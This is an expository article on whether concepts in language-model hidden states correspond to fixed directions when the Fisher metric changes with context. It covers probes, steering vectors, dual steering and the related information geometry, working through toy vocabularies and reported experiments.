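# Can a concept be one direction if the metric on hidden states changes with context?

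## What a fixed direction and a changing metric each claim

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the hidden states encode. Much of their work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as gender, sentiment or the language of a text corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Where that holds, a researcher can measure the concept by taking the dot product of a hidden state with a vector, and can change the concept by adding a vector to the hidden state.

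In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They trace its popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that networks "represent input features as directions in activation space". Most readers will take that to mean that each concept has one direction, which is the same for every text.

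Information geometry, a branch of mathematics that treats families of probability distributions as spaces with distances, complicates the idea that a concept is one direction. Applied to a language model, it puts two hidden states close together when they lead to similar predictions. This distance changes with the text, because the same step can barely alter the prediction after one sentence and change it greatly after another. Researchers use "one direction" for at least five different claims, and whether a concept can still be one direction depends on which claim is meant.

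### From hidden state to next token

Call the text a model has read so far the context. Each context gives one final hidden state, a vector λ with d entries, where d runs to several thousand in current models. The output layer holds an unembedding vector γ of the same length for each token. The dot product λ·γ is the token's logit, a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

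P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ_y) / Σ_z exp(λ·γ_z)

A vocabulary of four tokens can illustrate most of what follows. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use king, queen, roi and reine (the last two are French for king and queen) as an example of two concepts, gender and language, that can vary independently. We can assign them the two-dimensional unembedding vectors king (−1, −1), queen (1, −1), roi (−1, 1) and reine (1, 1), so that the first coordinate encodes gender and the second encodes language. At the hidden state λ = (0, 0), each token has probability 1/4. At λ = (2, 0), queen and reine together have 98.2% of the probability, and French and English remain equally likely.

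The theory is exact only at this last step of the network. Lee and colleagues point out that all existing proofs about linear structure apply to the final layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

### The Fisher metric

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far one prediction lies from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio P/Q over outcomes drawn from P, it equals zero only when P and Q agree, and its unit is the nat. For softmax predictions it has a convenient form. Write A(λ) for the logarithm of the sum in the denominator above, so that log P(y | λ) = λ·γ_y − A(λ). Then a step v from λ produces the divergence

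KL = A(λ + v) − A(λ) − v·∇A(λ)

The gradient ∇A(λ) is the average unembedding vector under the current prediction, written φ(λ); its entries also serve as a second set of coordinates for the same predictions, the dual coordinates. The right-hand side is therefore the gap between the curve A and its tangent at λ. For a small step that gap is half the second derivative along v, and differentiating A twice gives a covariance:

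KL ≈ ½ v'G(λ)v, with G(λ) = Cov[γ | λ] = Σ_y P(y | λ) (γ_y − φ)(γ_y − φ)'

The prime marks a transpose. G(λ) is the Fisher metric, which is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its current probability. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) builds its account of steering on this identity. The local approximation holds for parameterised distributions in general, and *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) gives the textbook version.

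Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret the metric G(λ) more concretely in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. Adding v to the hidden state changes token y's logit by v·γ_y, and v'G(λ)v is the variance of those changes under the model's current next-token distribution. Two steps of equal Euclidean length can therefore have very different effects. A step that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

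The approximation also works in real networks. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared predicted and measured KL for small steps in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, across 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. (The steps were at inner layers, so Picozzi used the pullback metric, which is G carried back through the layers in between.)

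G changes whenever the prediction does, because the covariance is weighted by the current token probabilities. After "The capital of France is", one token has nearly all the probability, so there is little variance and moving the hidden state in most directions barely changes the prediction. After "She opened the door and saw", hundreds of tokens are plausible, and many directions have a noticeable effect. Picozzi measured the number of such directions in 14 models from seven families. In every family, a formula using only the token probabilities predicted that number better than one that also used the unembedding vectors. The second formula was better at predicting how quickly the effect falls off from one direction to the next. Much of the metric's shape therefore depends on how concentrated the prediction is, which varies with context.

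### Probes and steering vectors

A probe β is a linear function that reads a concept from a hidden state λ. In the usual logistic form, the log-odds of the concept equal β·λ plus a constant. Researchers add a steering vector v to λ to change the concept. A computer stores both β and v as lists of d numbers, and many steering methods add the probe to the hidden state.

The steering vector and the probe behave differently, though, when the coordinates change. Park and colleagues observed in 2024 that applying any invertible linear map to the hidden states, and a compensating map to the unembedding vectors, leaves every dot product unchanged, and so every prediction too. The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for every such version of the model. Suppose the map stretches the first hidden coordinate by a factor of 10. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), because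 displacements stretch along with the states. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because it must give the same reading on the stretched states. The two vectors started out identical and now point 79 degrees apart, although the model's predictions have not changed.

An object that transforms like v is a vector, and one that transforms like β is a covector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns covectors into vectors consistently in every coordinate system sends everything to zero. A nonzero conversion needs extra structure, which a metric M supplies by pairing β with the vector M⁻¹β. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats steering entirely as a question of which M to choose, and adding the probe directly amounts to choosing the identity matrix. The advantage of the Fisher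 metric G is that it transforms along with the coordinates, so G⁻¹β is the same displacement whichever coordinates describe the hidden states.

The difference matters when a direction is moved from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between the hidden states of three models, using neutral text. A steering vector is moved from model A to model B with the map from A to B, but a probe must be moved from B back to A with the transpose of that map. Probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept 44–93% of the target's own steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fit the concept texts less well than neutral text.

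### Five meanings of "one direction"

| Claim | What has to hold at every λ | Does it need a metric? |
|---|---|---|
| The same readout works everywhere | One β gives the concept's log-odds | No |
| The same added vector shifts the concept everywhere | One v has β·v > 0 and leaves other concepts' log-odds alone | No |
| One vector does both jobs | The best steering vector for β stays the same | Yes, to turn β into v |
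| Equal steps have equal effect | v'G(λ)v stays constant | Yes for KL, no for log-odds |
| Angles between concepts stay fixed | The cosine of two concept vectors under G(λ) stays constant | Yes, up to overall scale |

The readout claim follows from the form of softmax. The log-odds of queen against king are λ·(γ_queen − γ_king), which is linear in λ whatever the context. If the differences queen − king, woman − man and reine − roi all point the same way, a single β can be used to read gender from every such pair. Park and colleagues proved this in 2024 and noted that the slope may differ from pair to pair. Whether the differences line up is an empirical question for each concept and model. Lee and colleagues cite OthelloGPT, a small model trained to continue records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece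 or your piece" reached 99%. Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. For example, models place the days of the week on a circle.

The added-vector claim doesn't depend on a metric either. Adding v raises the concept's log-odds by β·v from any starting point. Park and colleagues also require v to have a zero dot product with the readout of every concept that can vary independently of the target. These dot products all pair a vector with a covector, which doesn't involve lengths or angles.

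The claim that one vector can do both jobs is stronger, and Sadeghi and Becker tested its most literal form in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little before the middle of the network. For each concept they computed Δμ, the difference between the average hidden state of texts with and without it, and Σ, the covariance of hidden states within the two groups. From these they built a continuous family of directions, ranging from a regularised version of Σ⁻¹Δμ, which separates the two groups well, to Δμ itself, the most common steering vector. They compared steering effects at a fixed KL divergence on unrelated sentences, so that no direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more.

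The best probes ranked a text with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for Δμ. Steering worked best along directions closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers 21–64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, but directions closer to Δμ did better than both. That advantage shrank or vanished when the researchers probed and steered on matched texts. Across ten layers, probing and steering worked best along different directions in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

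This is good evidence against adding the probe's own coordinates, but weaker evidence against a fixed pair, with one β for reading and one v for steering in all contexts. The two ends of the family differ by the matrix Σ, which Sadeghi and Becker estimated once per concept and then held fixed, so Σ⁻¹ in effect serves as the metric. Using G instead gives the same steering vector from a given probe only if Σβ and G(λ)⁻¹β point the same way, and the experiment did not compare them.

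Whether equal steps have equal effects depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In the four-token vocabulary, adding (1, 0) raises the log-odds of a feminine word by 2 from any starting point. From λ1 = 0, this raises the probability of a feminine word from 50% to 88%, with a KL divergence of 0.434 nats. From λ1 = 2, it raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%, with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports the same pattern in real models. Behaviour responds almost linearly to small steering strengths and then flattens into an S-shaped curve, as one would expect from a linear effect on log-odds.

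Steering along v changes the log-odds between any two tokens at a constant rate, but a single token's probability can change direction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified transformer that as steering grows stronger, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, and that the peak comes at a different strength in each context. They found matching behaviour in eleven language models. The formulas above explain this. Along v, the logarithm of a token's probability changes at the rate v·γ_y minus the average of v·γ under the current prediction. That average changes at the rate v'G(λ)v, which is never negative. A token's probability starts to fall once the average exceeds its v·γ_y, which eventually happens to every token except those with the largest v·γ.

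The metric defines the angle between two concepts. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by how much structure they need. A cosine needs an inner product only up to overall scale, while the size of an intervention also needs the scale. Because G(λ) changes with context, the angle between two fixed vectors can differ in every context. One way to avoid this is to use the same inner product in all contexts, as Park and colleagues did in 2024 with their causal inner product, which makes freely varying concepts orthogonal.

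### When one vector can do both jobs

"Best steering vector" needs a definition, and the recent work on Fisher geometry has settled on one. Suppose a probe's reading should change by a set amount ε. Every v with β·v = ε achieves that. The minimum-disturbance direction is the one that does it at the lowest KL divergence, so it minimises ½ v'G(λ)v subject to β·v = ε. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the derivative vanishes where

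G(λ)v = μβ

and, if G is invertible, the solution is v = ε G(λ)⁻¹β / (β'G(λ)⁻¹β). Wang and colleagues derive the step in this way. Picozzi shows that it is unique and that any other step with the same effect costs extra, by half its squared distance from the best one. Park and colleagues reach the same equation by moving in a straight line through the dual coordinates.

For one fixed v to be the best choice in every context, the equation has to hold everywhere with the same v and the same β:

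G(λ)v = c(λ)β for every λ, with c(λ) any positive number

This alignment condition requires only that the direction of G(λ)v stay fixed. The number c(λ) may vary freely, so the KL divergence produced by a step may vary with context. Using the probe itself as the step direction is the special case v = β, which makes β an eigenvector of every G(λ). This special case depends on the choice of coordinates, since a stretch like the one above breaks it, but the general condition on the pair v and β holds under any such change.

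The condition also has a statistical interpretation. For any step u that leaves the probe's reading unchanged (β·u = 0), alignment requires u'G(λ)v = 0. This means that across tokens, weighted by the current prediction, the logit changes caused by v are uncorrelated with those caused by u. If they were correlated, adding a small multiple of u to v could lower the KL divergence without changing the probe's reading.

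The equation may have no solution when a prediction is very confident. In an example from Park and colleagues, only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, so G captures only the difference between those two words. No step can then satisfy the equation for a gender probe that points from "father" to "mother". In practice, Park and colleagues solve (G + αI)v = εβ, where α is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. In directions where G is much smaller than α, the solution follows β itself, so in the most confident contexts the method gets closer to simply adding the probe.

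### Four tokens: the metric changes and the direction stays

In the royal vocabulary the softmax splits into two factors, one for gender and one for language:

P = [exp(±λ1) / (2 cosh λ1)] × [exp(±λ2) / (2 cosh λ2)]

Under any prediction, then, the two coordinates of γ are independent. Each takes the value 1 or −1, the first has mean tanh λ1, and its variance is 1 − tanh² λ1 = sech² λ1. The second works the same way, so

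G(λ) = diag(sech² λ1, sech² λ2)

The first entry of G falls from 1 at λ1 = 0 to 0.071 at λ1 = 2, so the squared length of a small step along the gender axis shrinks to about a fourteenth of what it was. The language entry is still 1 at λ = (2, 0), so the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes too, from 45 degrees at the origin to 75 degrees.

None of this affects the gender direction, which shows that a changing metric does not by itself rule out a global direction. The probe for gender is β = (1, 0), up to scale, and G(λ)(1, 0) = sech² λ1 · (1, 0). The alignment condition holds at every λ with c(λ) = sech² λ1, so (1, 0) is both the probe and the minimum-disturbance direction in every context.

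### A fifth token: the direction tilts

Now add the word "friend", which Park and colleagues use in 2026 as their example of a token that carries no gender, and place it at (0, 0). Its logit is always zero. Let s stand for the total probability of the four royal words. At λ = (1, 1), s is 0.905 and "friend" has the remaining 0.095. The variance of each coordinate is s − s² tanh² 1 = 0.430, and the covariance between them, which used to be zero, is s(1 − s) tanh² 1 = 0.050:

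G(1, 1) ≈ [[0.430, 0.050], [0.050, 0.430]]

The log-odds of queen against king are still 2λ1 everywhere, so the readout is still global. Adding (1, 0) still raises those log-odds by 2 and doesn't change the odds of French against English. But the minimum-disturbance direction, G⁻¹(1, 0), is now proportional to (0.430, −0.050), so it has tilted 6.6 degrees towards English.

Starting from (1, 1), a move along (1, 0) makes the royal words as a group more probable and "friend" less probable. Reducing λ2 a little slows the fall in "friend" by about 12%, which is why the best direction for changing gender tilts towards English. At (−1, 1), where the prediction favours roi, a move towards the feminine at first makes the royal words less probable and "friend" more probable, so the best direction there tilts towards French.

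| λ | Probability of "friend" | Variance along gender | Covariance of gender and language | Tilt of the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | none |
| (1, 0) | 0.139 | 0.431 | 0 | none |
| (1, 1) | 0.095 | 0.430 | 0.050 | 6.6° towards English |
| (−1, 1) | 0.095 | 0.430 | −0.050 | 6.6° towards French |
| (2, 2) | 0.017 | 0.085 | 0.016 | 10.5° towards English |

The second and third rows separate the two effects. The variance along gender is almost the same at (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the gender step has about the same length under the metric in both places, but the best direction differs. The tilt comes from the correlation between gender and language, which depends on the context.

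Steering straight from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) along the gender axis raises the probability of "friend" from 0.095 to 0.139 at the halfway point, then lowers it to 0.095 again. Park and colleagues describe the same kind of leak in real models. When they steered Gemma-3-4B with a probe for third-person verb forms, adding the probe directly moved a lot of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way. Steps that followed the Fisher metric moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

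How much the tilt matters depends on what steering should preserve. At (1, 1), the tilted step produces the same change in the reading with only 1.3% less KL divergence. It also disturbs the language concept, lowering the log-odds of French by about 0.12 for every 1.0 it adds to the log-odds of a feminine word. By the 2024 standard of Park and colleagues, under which a steering vector must not change the odds within any other concept, (1, 0) remains the right vector and the tilted one is wrong. By their 2026 standard, which covers the whole distribution over everything except the target, the tilted step is better. They argue for the newer standard because the odds within a pair can stay constant while the pair's total probability rises or collapses, and readers of the output notice the probabilities. That seems right for judging a model's behaviour, but it means "without side effects" no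 longer has the meaning it had when the field first proved its theorems about global directions.

Neutral words do not by themselves cause the tilt. Replacing the single neutral word "friend" with two, "monarch" at (0, −1) and its French counterpart "monarque" at (0, 1), makes the covariance between gender and language vanish at every λ, as it did with four tokens. It vanishes because the six words form a complete grid, with a masculine, a neutral and a feminine word in each language.

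The alignment condition requires the grid in general. Each hidden state can be described by its reading β·λ and by coordinates along directions that don't change the reading. If alignment holds at every λ, all mixed second derivatives of A between the reading and the other coordinates are zero, so A is a function of the reading plus a function of the other coordinates. A splits this way only when, for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the logit change v·γ is independent of everything else about γ. Each value of the concept must therefore occur with every combination of the other features, in the same proportions.

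No real vocabulary looks like that. English has no feminine counterpart of "the" or of a comma, so exact alignment at every λ is impossible for gender, and probably for any other concept of interest. However, real contexts produce only some of the possible hidden states, and alignment might hold closely enough across those. Park and colleagues assumed a version of the independence condition in 2024 to estimate their causal inner product, and noted that their proof needs only zero correlation under a uniform draw. With "friend" in the vocabulary, gender and language meet that weaker condition, since their covariance at λ = (0, 0) is zero, but the best direction still tilts as soon as the prediction leans towards both a gender and a language.

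## The view that directions need no metric

The alignment condition for a global direction is strict. It requires a probe's best steering vector, as measured by G, to be the same in every context. The condition fails in realistic vocabularies, but this matters less if it was the wrong requirement. Whether two vectors in different contexts point the same way is a separate question from their lengths or the angles they make, and geometry has a separate tool for answering it.

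### What makes two directions the same

That tool is a connection, which matches each vector at one point with a vector at a neighbouring point. *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (Nielsen, 2018) treats a connection as independent of the metric, which gives the lengths and angles of vectors at a single point. Parallel transport uses the connection to carry a vector along a path. If the result never depends on the path, the connection is flat, and "the same direction in every context" has an exact meaning however much the metric changes.

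On a hiker's map, grid north is the same direction everywhere, although walking a kilometre north may take ten minutes in one valley and an hour in the next. The grid corresponds to a flat connection and the walking time to the metric.

Softmax predictions have two flat connections. Two steps are the same under the exponential connection if they change the λ coordinates by the same amounts, and the same under the mixture connection if they change the dual coordinates φ by the same amounts. Each connection has its own straight lines, and *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) stresses that these lines are not the shortest routes. *Reframing of Information Geometry via Symmetric Teleparallel Gravity* (2026) notes that nobody uses the metric to measure distance in such a space. Pistone writes in *Information Geometry of the Probability Simplex* (2019) that the key contribution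 of Shun-ichi Amari, who developed much of the field, was to show that the Fisher metric is only one of several structures of interest on a family of distributions.

### Two coordinate systems for the same predictions

Both coordinate systems come from A(λ), the logarithm of the softmax denominator, or log-normaliser. Differentiating it gives the average unembedding vector:

∇A(λ) = Σ_y exp(λ·γ_y) γ_y / Σ_z exp(λ·γ_z) = Σ_y P(y | λ) γ_y = φ(λ)

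For any two predictions, the KL divergence is the gap between A and its tangent at λ₀:

KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) = A(λ₁) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ₁ − λ₀)

Mathematicians call such a gap, for any convex function, a Bregman divergence. If the unembedding vectors vary in all d directions, A is strictly convex and each φ belongs to exactly one λ. The gradient of the convex conjugate A*(φ) = λ·φ − A(λ) recovers λ from φ. A* is the average of log P, which is the negative entropy of the prediction. The KL divergence is also the Bregman divergence of A*, with the two predictions in the opposite order, so neither coordinate system is more fundamental.

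A probe β can naturally be added to the dual coordinates φ, which are the average of the unembedding vectors. When someone stretches the coordinates of λ, the unembedding vectors shrink to compensate, so φ shrinks just as β does. Adding β to φ therefore gives the same prediction in every coordinate system, without a metric to convert one into the other.

The two kinds of constant direction also fit together. A small step v in λ changes φ by Gv, so the λ-step that changes φ by β is G⁻¹β. The inner product of these two steps under the Fisher metric is

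v'G(G⁻¹β) = v·β

G cancels, so the result is the same in every context. Nielsen gives the general rule: if one vector moves by one connection and the other vector by its dual, their inner product never changes. The five-token vocabulary (king, queen, roi, reine and "friend") illustrates this with v = β = (1, 0):

| λ | Squared length of v | λ-step that changes φ by β | Inner product of the two steps |
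|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.800 | (1.25, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.430 | (2.36, −0.27) | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.085 | (12.15, −2.26) | 1 |

From the top row to the bottom, the length of v falls by about two thirds, and the λ-step for β grows and changes direction. The pairing between the steering vector and the probe does not change.

The exponential connection keeps each token's logit change the same. The mixture connection keeps each token's probability change the same, at least when any distribution over tokens is possible. *Information Geometry Formalism for the Spatially Homogeneous Boltzmann Equation* (2015) gives the rules for both. Exponential transport takes a set of changes and subtracts their average under the new distribution, so that they average to zero again. Mixture transport rescales relative changes so that the absolute changes stay fixed. A language model's output layer with d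 dimensions cannot produce every distribution over its vocabulary, so the mixture connection preserves only the change in the average unembedding vector.

### Two straight lines between two predictions

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues show that the choice of connection has visible effects. They took two final hidden states and moved from one to the other in a straight line, once in λ and once in φ.

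A straight line in λ averages the logits, which is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the two predicted distributions and rescaling it to sum to one. A token is therefore likely in the middle only if it is reasonably likely at both ends. Suppose one context gives "Paris" 0.9, "Berlin" 0.001 and "the" 0.099, and another context swaps the two cities. Halfway along the line in λ, "the" has 62% of the probability and each city has 19%. Halfway along the line in φ, each city has 45% and "the" still has 9.9%.

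Park and colleagues compare the λ-midpoint's behaviour to a logical AND and the φ-midpoint's to an OR. In Google's language model Gemma-3-4B, the λ-midpoint between a context that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin" favoured words such as "the" and "called". In MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, the λ-midpoint between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog, while the φ-midpoint spread the probability over the pictures that suited either caption.

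They prove that every point on the λ-line minimises a weighted sum of KL(P ‖ P₀) and KL(P ‖ P₁), where P is the new prediction. This sum is large if P gives high probability to anything that is unlikely under either endpoint. Every point on the φ-line minimises the same sum with the arguments reversed, which is large if P gives low probability to anything that is likely under either endpoint.

Park and colleagues describe the φ-line as a linear mixture of the two predictions, which overstates the case for a small output layer. The φ-midpoint is the prediction closest to the mixture among those the model can make. In the royal vocabulary, the midpoint between λ = (−2, −2), which favours "king", and λ = (2, 2), which favours "reine", is (0, 0) along both lines. All the tokens are equally likely there, whereas a mixture would put nearly all the probability on "king" and "reine". A model with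 thousands of dimensions can come closer to a mixture, and the measured φ-lines did look like mixtures.

### Adding the probe to the dual coordinates

Park and colleagues call the usual method of adding β to λ a type mismatch, because β is a covector and λ is not. The addition makes sense only if the two kinds of object coincide, as they do in Euclidean geometry.

*Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2024) applies the same check to training. The gradient of a loss is a linear function of changes to the weights, so an optimiser needs a map to turn it into a change of weights. Plain gradient descent omits this map, in effect choosing the identity, and still trains networks. A type mismatch therefore shows an unstated choice of metric, which may or may not be harmful.

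Dual steering avoids the mismatch by moving φ instead:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

Suppose that the probe gives the concept's probability exactly at every λ, as the logistic function of β·λ + b. Park and colleagues prove that, among all hidden states with a given target reading β·λ = c, the one with the lowest KL(P₀ ‖ P) lies on the dual path, provided that a lowest one exists.

The proof needs only the Bregman form. With λ₀ fixed, KL(P₀ ‖ P) equals A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ plus a constant, so its gradient in λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, no movement within the set β·λ = c can lower the divergence, so the gradient is perpendicular to every u with β·u = 0 and is therefore a multiple of β. The minimum-disturbance direction is the direction of the first small step along this path, but the theorem covers changes of any size.

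Steering has to change the prediction, so its aim can't simply be low total KL. The second half of the theorem deals with this by assuming that predictions are concept-factorizable. After "He is my", for example, the model might predict "father", "mother" or "friend". Factorizability means that we can describe the prediction as two independent choices. One is content, here "parent" or "friend". The other is gender, which has the same odds for every pair of words and has no effect on neutral words. Ideal steering towards the feminine would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

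Under this assumption the divergence splits in two:

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = m₀ · KL(concept₀ ‖ concept) + KL(content₀ ‖ content)

Here m₀ is the probability of the paired words before steering. Fixing the probe's reading also fixes the concept's probability and the term that contains m₀, so whatever minimises the total also minimises the change in content.

This argument fails when the two distributions in the divergence are swapped. Suppose a linear probe reads the concept from φ, so the matching way to steer is to add the probe's vector to λ. This minimises KL(P ‖ P₀), in which the concept term is weighted by the probability of the paired words after steering. The total can therefore fall simply because those words become less likely. Park and colleagues give this as the reason steering in a straight line in λ tends to leak probability to unrelated words.

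Wang and colleagues show that a prediction factorizes exactly when the log-odds within each pair are the same for all pairs. This holds at every λ if all pairs have the same difference vector, as queen − king and reine − roi do in the royal vocabulary. A global readout requires less. If one pair's difference vector is twice another's, a single probe still reads the concept from both, but their log-odds agree only where both are zero. Wang and colleagues also point out that a prediction can factorize at one hidden state but at no other state along a path.

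However, factorizability is a much weaker condition than alignment. It allows any number of neutral words and doesn't require a complete grid of features. The five-token vocabulary factorizes at every λ, even though its best gender direction tilts.

### Results on a language model and an image model

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B with four concepts. Three change a verb from its base form to the third person, the -ing form or the past tense, and the fourth changes English to French. They collected more than 300 word pairs and took hidden states from 10,000 passages of web text. They kept contexts in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of a concept and together had at least 70% of the probability.

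In MetaCLIP-2, the caption provides λ, each image provides a vector γ, and softmax gives a probability for every image. The concepts are changes such as "dog" to "cat" in photographs and "blue" to "red" in synthetic pictures. A picture of a dog with a bicycle pairs with one of a cat with a bicycle. A picture with both a dog and a cat has no partner, so it counts as neutral.

They built two probes for each concept. The primal mean difference is the average λ of contexts with the target attribute minus the average λ of contexts with the base attribute. The dual mean difference does the same with φ. Both separated the two groups well in contexts held back for testing. The researchers then added each probe to λ (ordinary steering) and to φ (dual steering), and compared the methods at equal probability of the target concept. They used three measures of unwanted change:

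- the total probability of the paired tokens or images, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the content distributions before and after steering;
- the change in the ranking of contents, measured as the change in 1/rank and weighted by starting probability, so that a fall from first to second place counts far more than a fall from 101st to 102nd.

In their main comparisons, which used the dual mean difference, dual steering did better on all three. The difference is clearest in the image model. When they steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs with ordinary steering, the most likely image partway through was one with both animals. Dual steering moved probability directly from pictures of cats to pictures of dogs.

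Ordinary steering worked much better with the primal mean difference. For several concepts, it kept the probability of the paired items steady and the content divergence low, although the ranking of contents could still shift a lot. Park and colleagues explain that this happens when nearly all the probability starts on paired items and the steering direction raises their logits more than those of neutral items. Their selection of contexts makes these conditions more likely than in ordinary text, so the test may overstate how well ordinary steering works.

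The good result also fits the view that directions need no metric, perhaps better than Park and colleagues acknowledge. A difference between average hidden states is a vector, so adding it to λ involves no type mismatch, and the exponential connection makes it the same direction in every context. The mismatch comes from adding the dual mean difference to λ. Sadeghi and Becker's finding that steering works best near the difference of means also fits this view, although they worked in the middle layers.

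But types can't fully explain the steering results. Adding the primal mean difference to φ is the reverse type mismatch, yet Park and colleagues report that dual steering still preserved unrelated content better overall with either probe. This is probably because both probes overlap enough with the concept for the curved path to help.

### The best path bends in λ

The most obvious objection is that dual steering does not give back a fixed steering vector. In the five-token vocabulary, suppose dual steering changes the gender by moving λ from (−1, 1), which favours "roi", to (1, 1), which favours "reine". The second dual coordinate stays at 0.689 throughout, but the language coordinate of λ rises from 1 to 1.08 at the halfway point and then returns to 1. A fixed steering vector would move λ in a straight line between the same two states, keeping the language coordinate at 1.

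At the halfway point, "friend" has a probability of 0.132 on the dual path and 0.139 on the straight one. The content divergence there is about 15% lower on the dual path, at 0.0077 nats instead of 0.0091. Some divergence remains even though this vocabulary satisfies every assumption of the theorem, because two coordinates are too few to change the gender while holding both the language and the probability of "friend" constant. The theorem guarantees the smallest unwanted change that the output layer allows, which may still be large.

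The path is straight in φ, and the same β generates it from every starting point, so a defender of the view can reply that it looks curved only because we plotted it in the wrong coordinates. That is correct as geometry, but in practice a researcher can add a fixed steering vector without looking at the prediction, whereas dual steering requires G at every step. The mixture connection lets us define the direction without a metric, but we still need the metric to follow it in λ.

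The two connections also disagree with each other. The vector (1, 0) is constant in λ, but the change it makes in φ turns by 6.6 degrees between the origin and (1, 1). The connections agree everywhere only under the alignment condition. Each concept therefore has a fixed vector, which has a constant effect on log-odds, and a fixed covector, which generates the least disruptive path.

Nielsen describes an infinite family of connections that includes both flat ones, so choosing those two needs a reason. The Levi-Civita connection, halfway between them, preserves lengths and angles, but the result of moving a direction between contexts then usually depends on the path. The best reason to choose the flat pair is that it matches things we can measure in a model: one connection keeps logit changes constant, and the other keeps changes in the average unembedding vector constant. Flatness alone is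 a weak reason, because it makes the mathematics convenient but doesn't show that the model uses those coordinates. The argument applies only to the output layer, because earlier layers have no such coordinates in general.

### The probe has to be right everywhere

The theorem assumes that a probe's reading determines the concept's probability at every λ, including hidden states that no text produces. Park and colleagues checked this by comparing steered states with natural ones. Dual steering typically gave the target concept a lower probability than natural contexts did at the same probe reading, so the assumption fails in practice.

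The direction of the error makes sense, because a method that optimises against a probe tends to exploit the probe's mistakes. Dual steering raises the probe's reading while disturbing the model's prediction as little as possible. If the probe has picked up something besides the concept, such as a topic that often accompanies it, raising that instead may disturb the prediction less.

Park and colleagues reply that dual steering still preserved unrelated content better than ordinary steering at equal concept probability. That comparison is fair because it uses the probability of the actual words rather than the probe's reading, but it supports the method more than the theorem. The view also requires a correct global probe for the concept, which no connection can supply. A connection specifies which covectors are the same in two contexts, but not whether a covector fitted in one set of contexts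 still measures the concept in another.

### When only a few tokens are plausible

Any vector can be added to λ, but φ is an average of unembedding vectors, so it must stay inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In the royal vocabulary, this is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). Starting from λ = (1, 1), where φ = (0.689, 0.689), adding tβ to φ keeps it inside the square only while t is below 0.311. As t approaches that limit, λ1 grows without bound. Beyond it, no hidden state has the required φ.

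Fienberg, Rinaldo and Zhou (2009), in *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families*, prove the general version for a broad class of distributions that includes softmax. Every point inside the hull corresponds to a prediction, and a sequence of predictions can approach the boundary only if its λ grows without limit. Each face of the hull corresponds to predictions that give probability only to the tokens on that face, and the rank of the Fisher matrix G there equals the face's dimension. If only "father" and "uncle" have nonzero probability, the face is a line segment and G has rank one.

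A real softmax never reaches the boundary, since every token keeps some probability, but it can get so close that G is singular for practical purposes. Park and colleagues found that this happens often. The small-step formula then breaks down even where the destination exists. In the four-token vocabulary at λ = (−10, 0), the prediction is almost certainly masculine, and the variance along gender is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. The formula therefore gives a step of 1.2 million units to raise φ1 by 0.01, although the hidden state with that φ1 is only 7.4 units away.

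To fix this, they replace G with G + αI, where α = 0.005, when solving for the step. They discard the length of the solution, take a short step in its direction, recompute G and repeat. To make this computationally feasible, they use only the 20,000 most likely tokens and solve the equation approximately with about 20 rounds of the conjugate gradient method.

Park and colleagues say that a regularised step in a confident context slightly raises the prediction's entropy, which increases the concept's variance until G can support a proper dual step. Their measurements fit this account. The angle between the actual change in φ and the probe narrowed over the first few steps, then widened again as the path neared another part of the boundary. Ordinary steering was less well aligned throughout.

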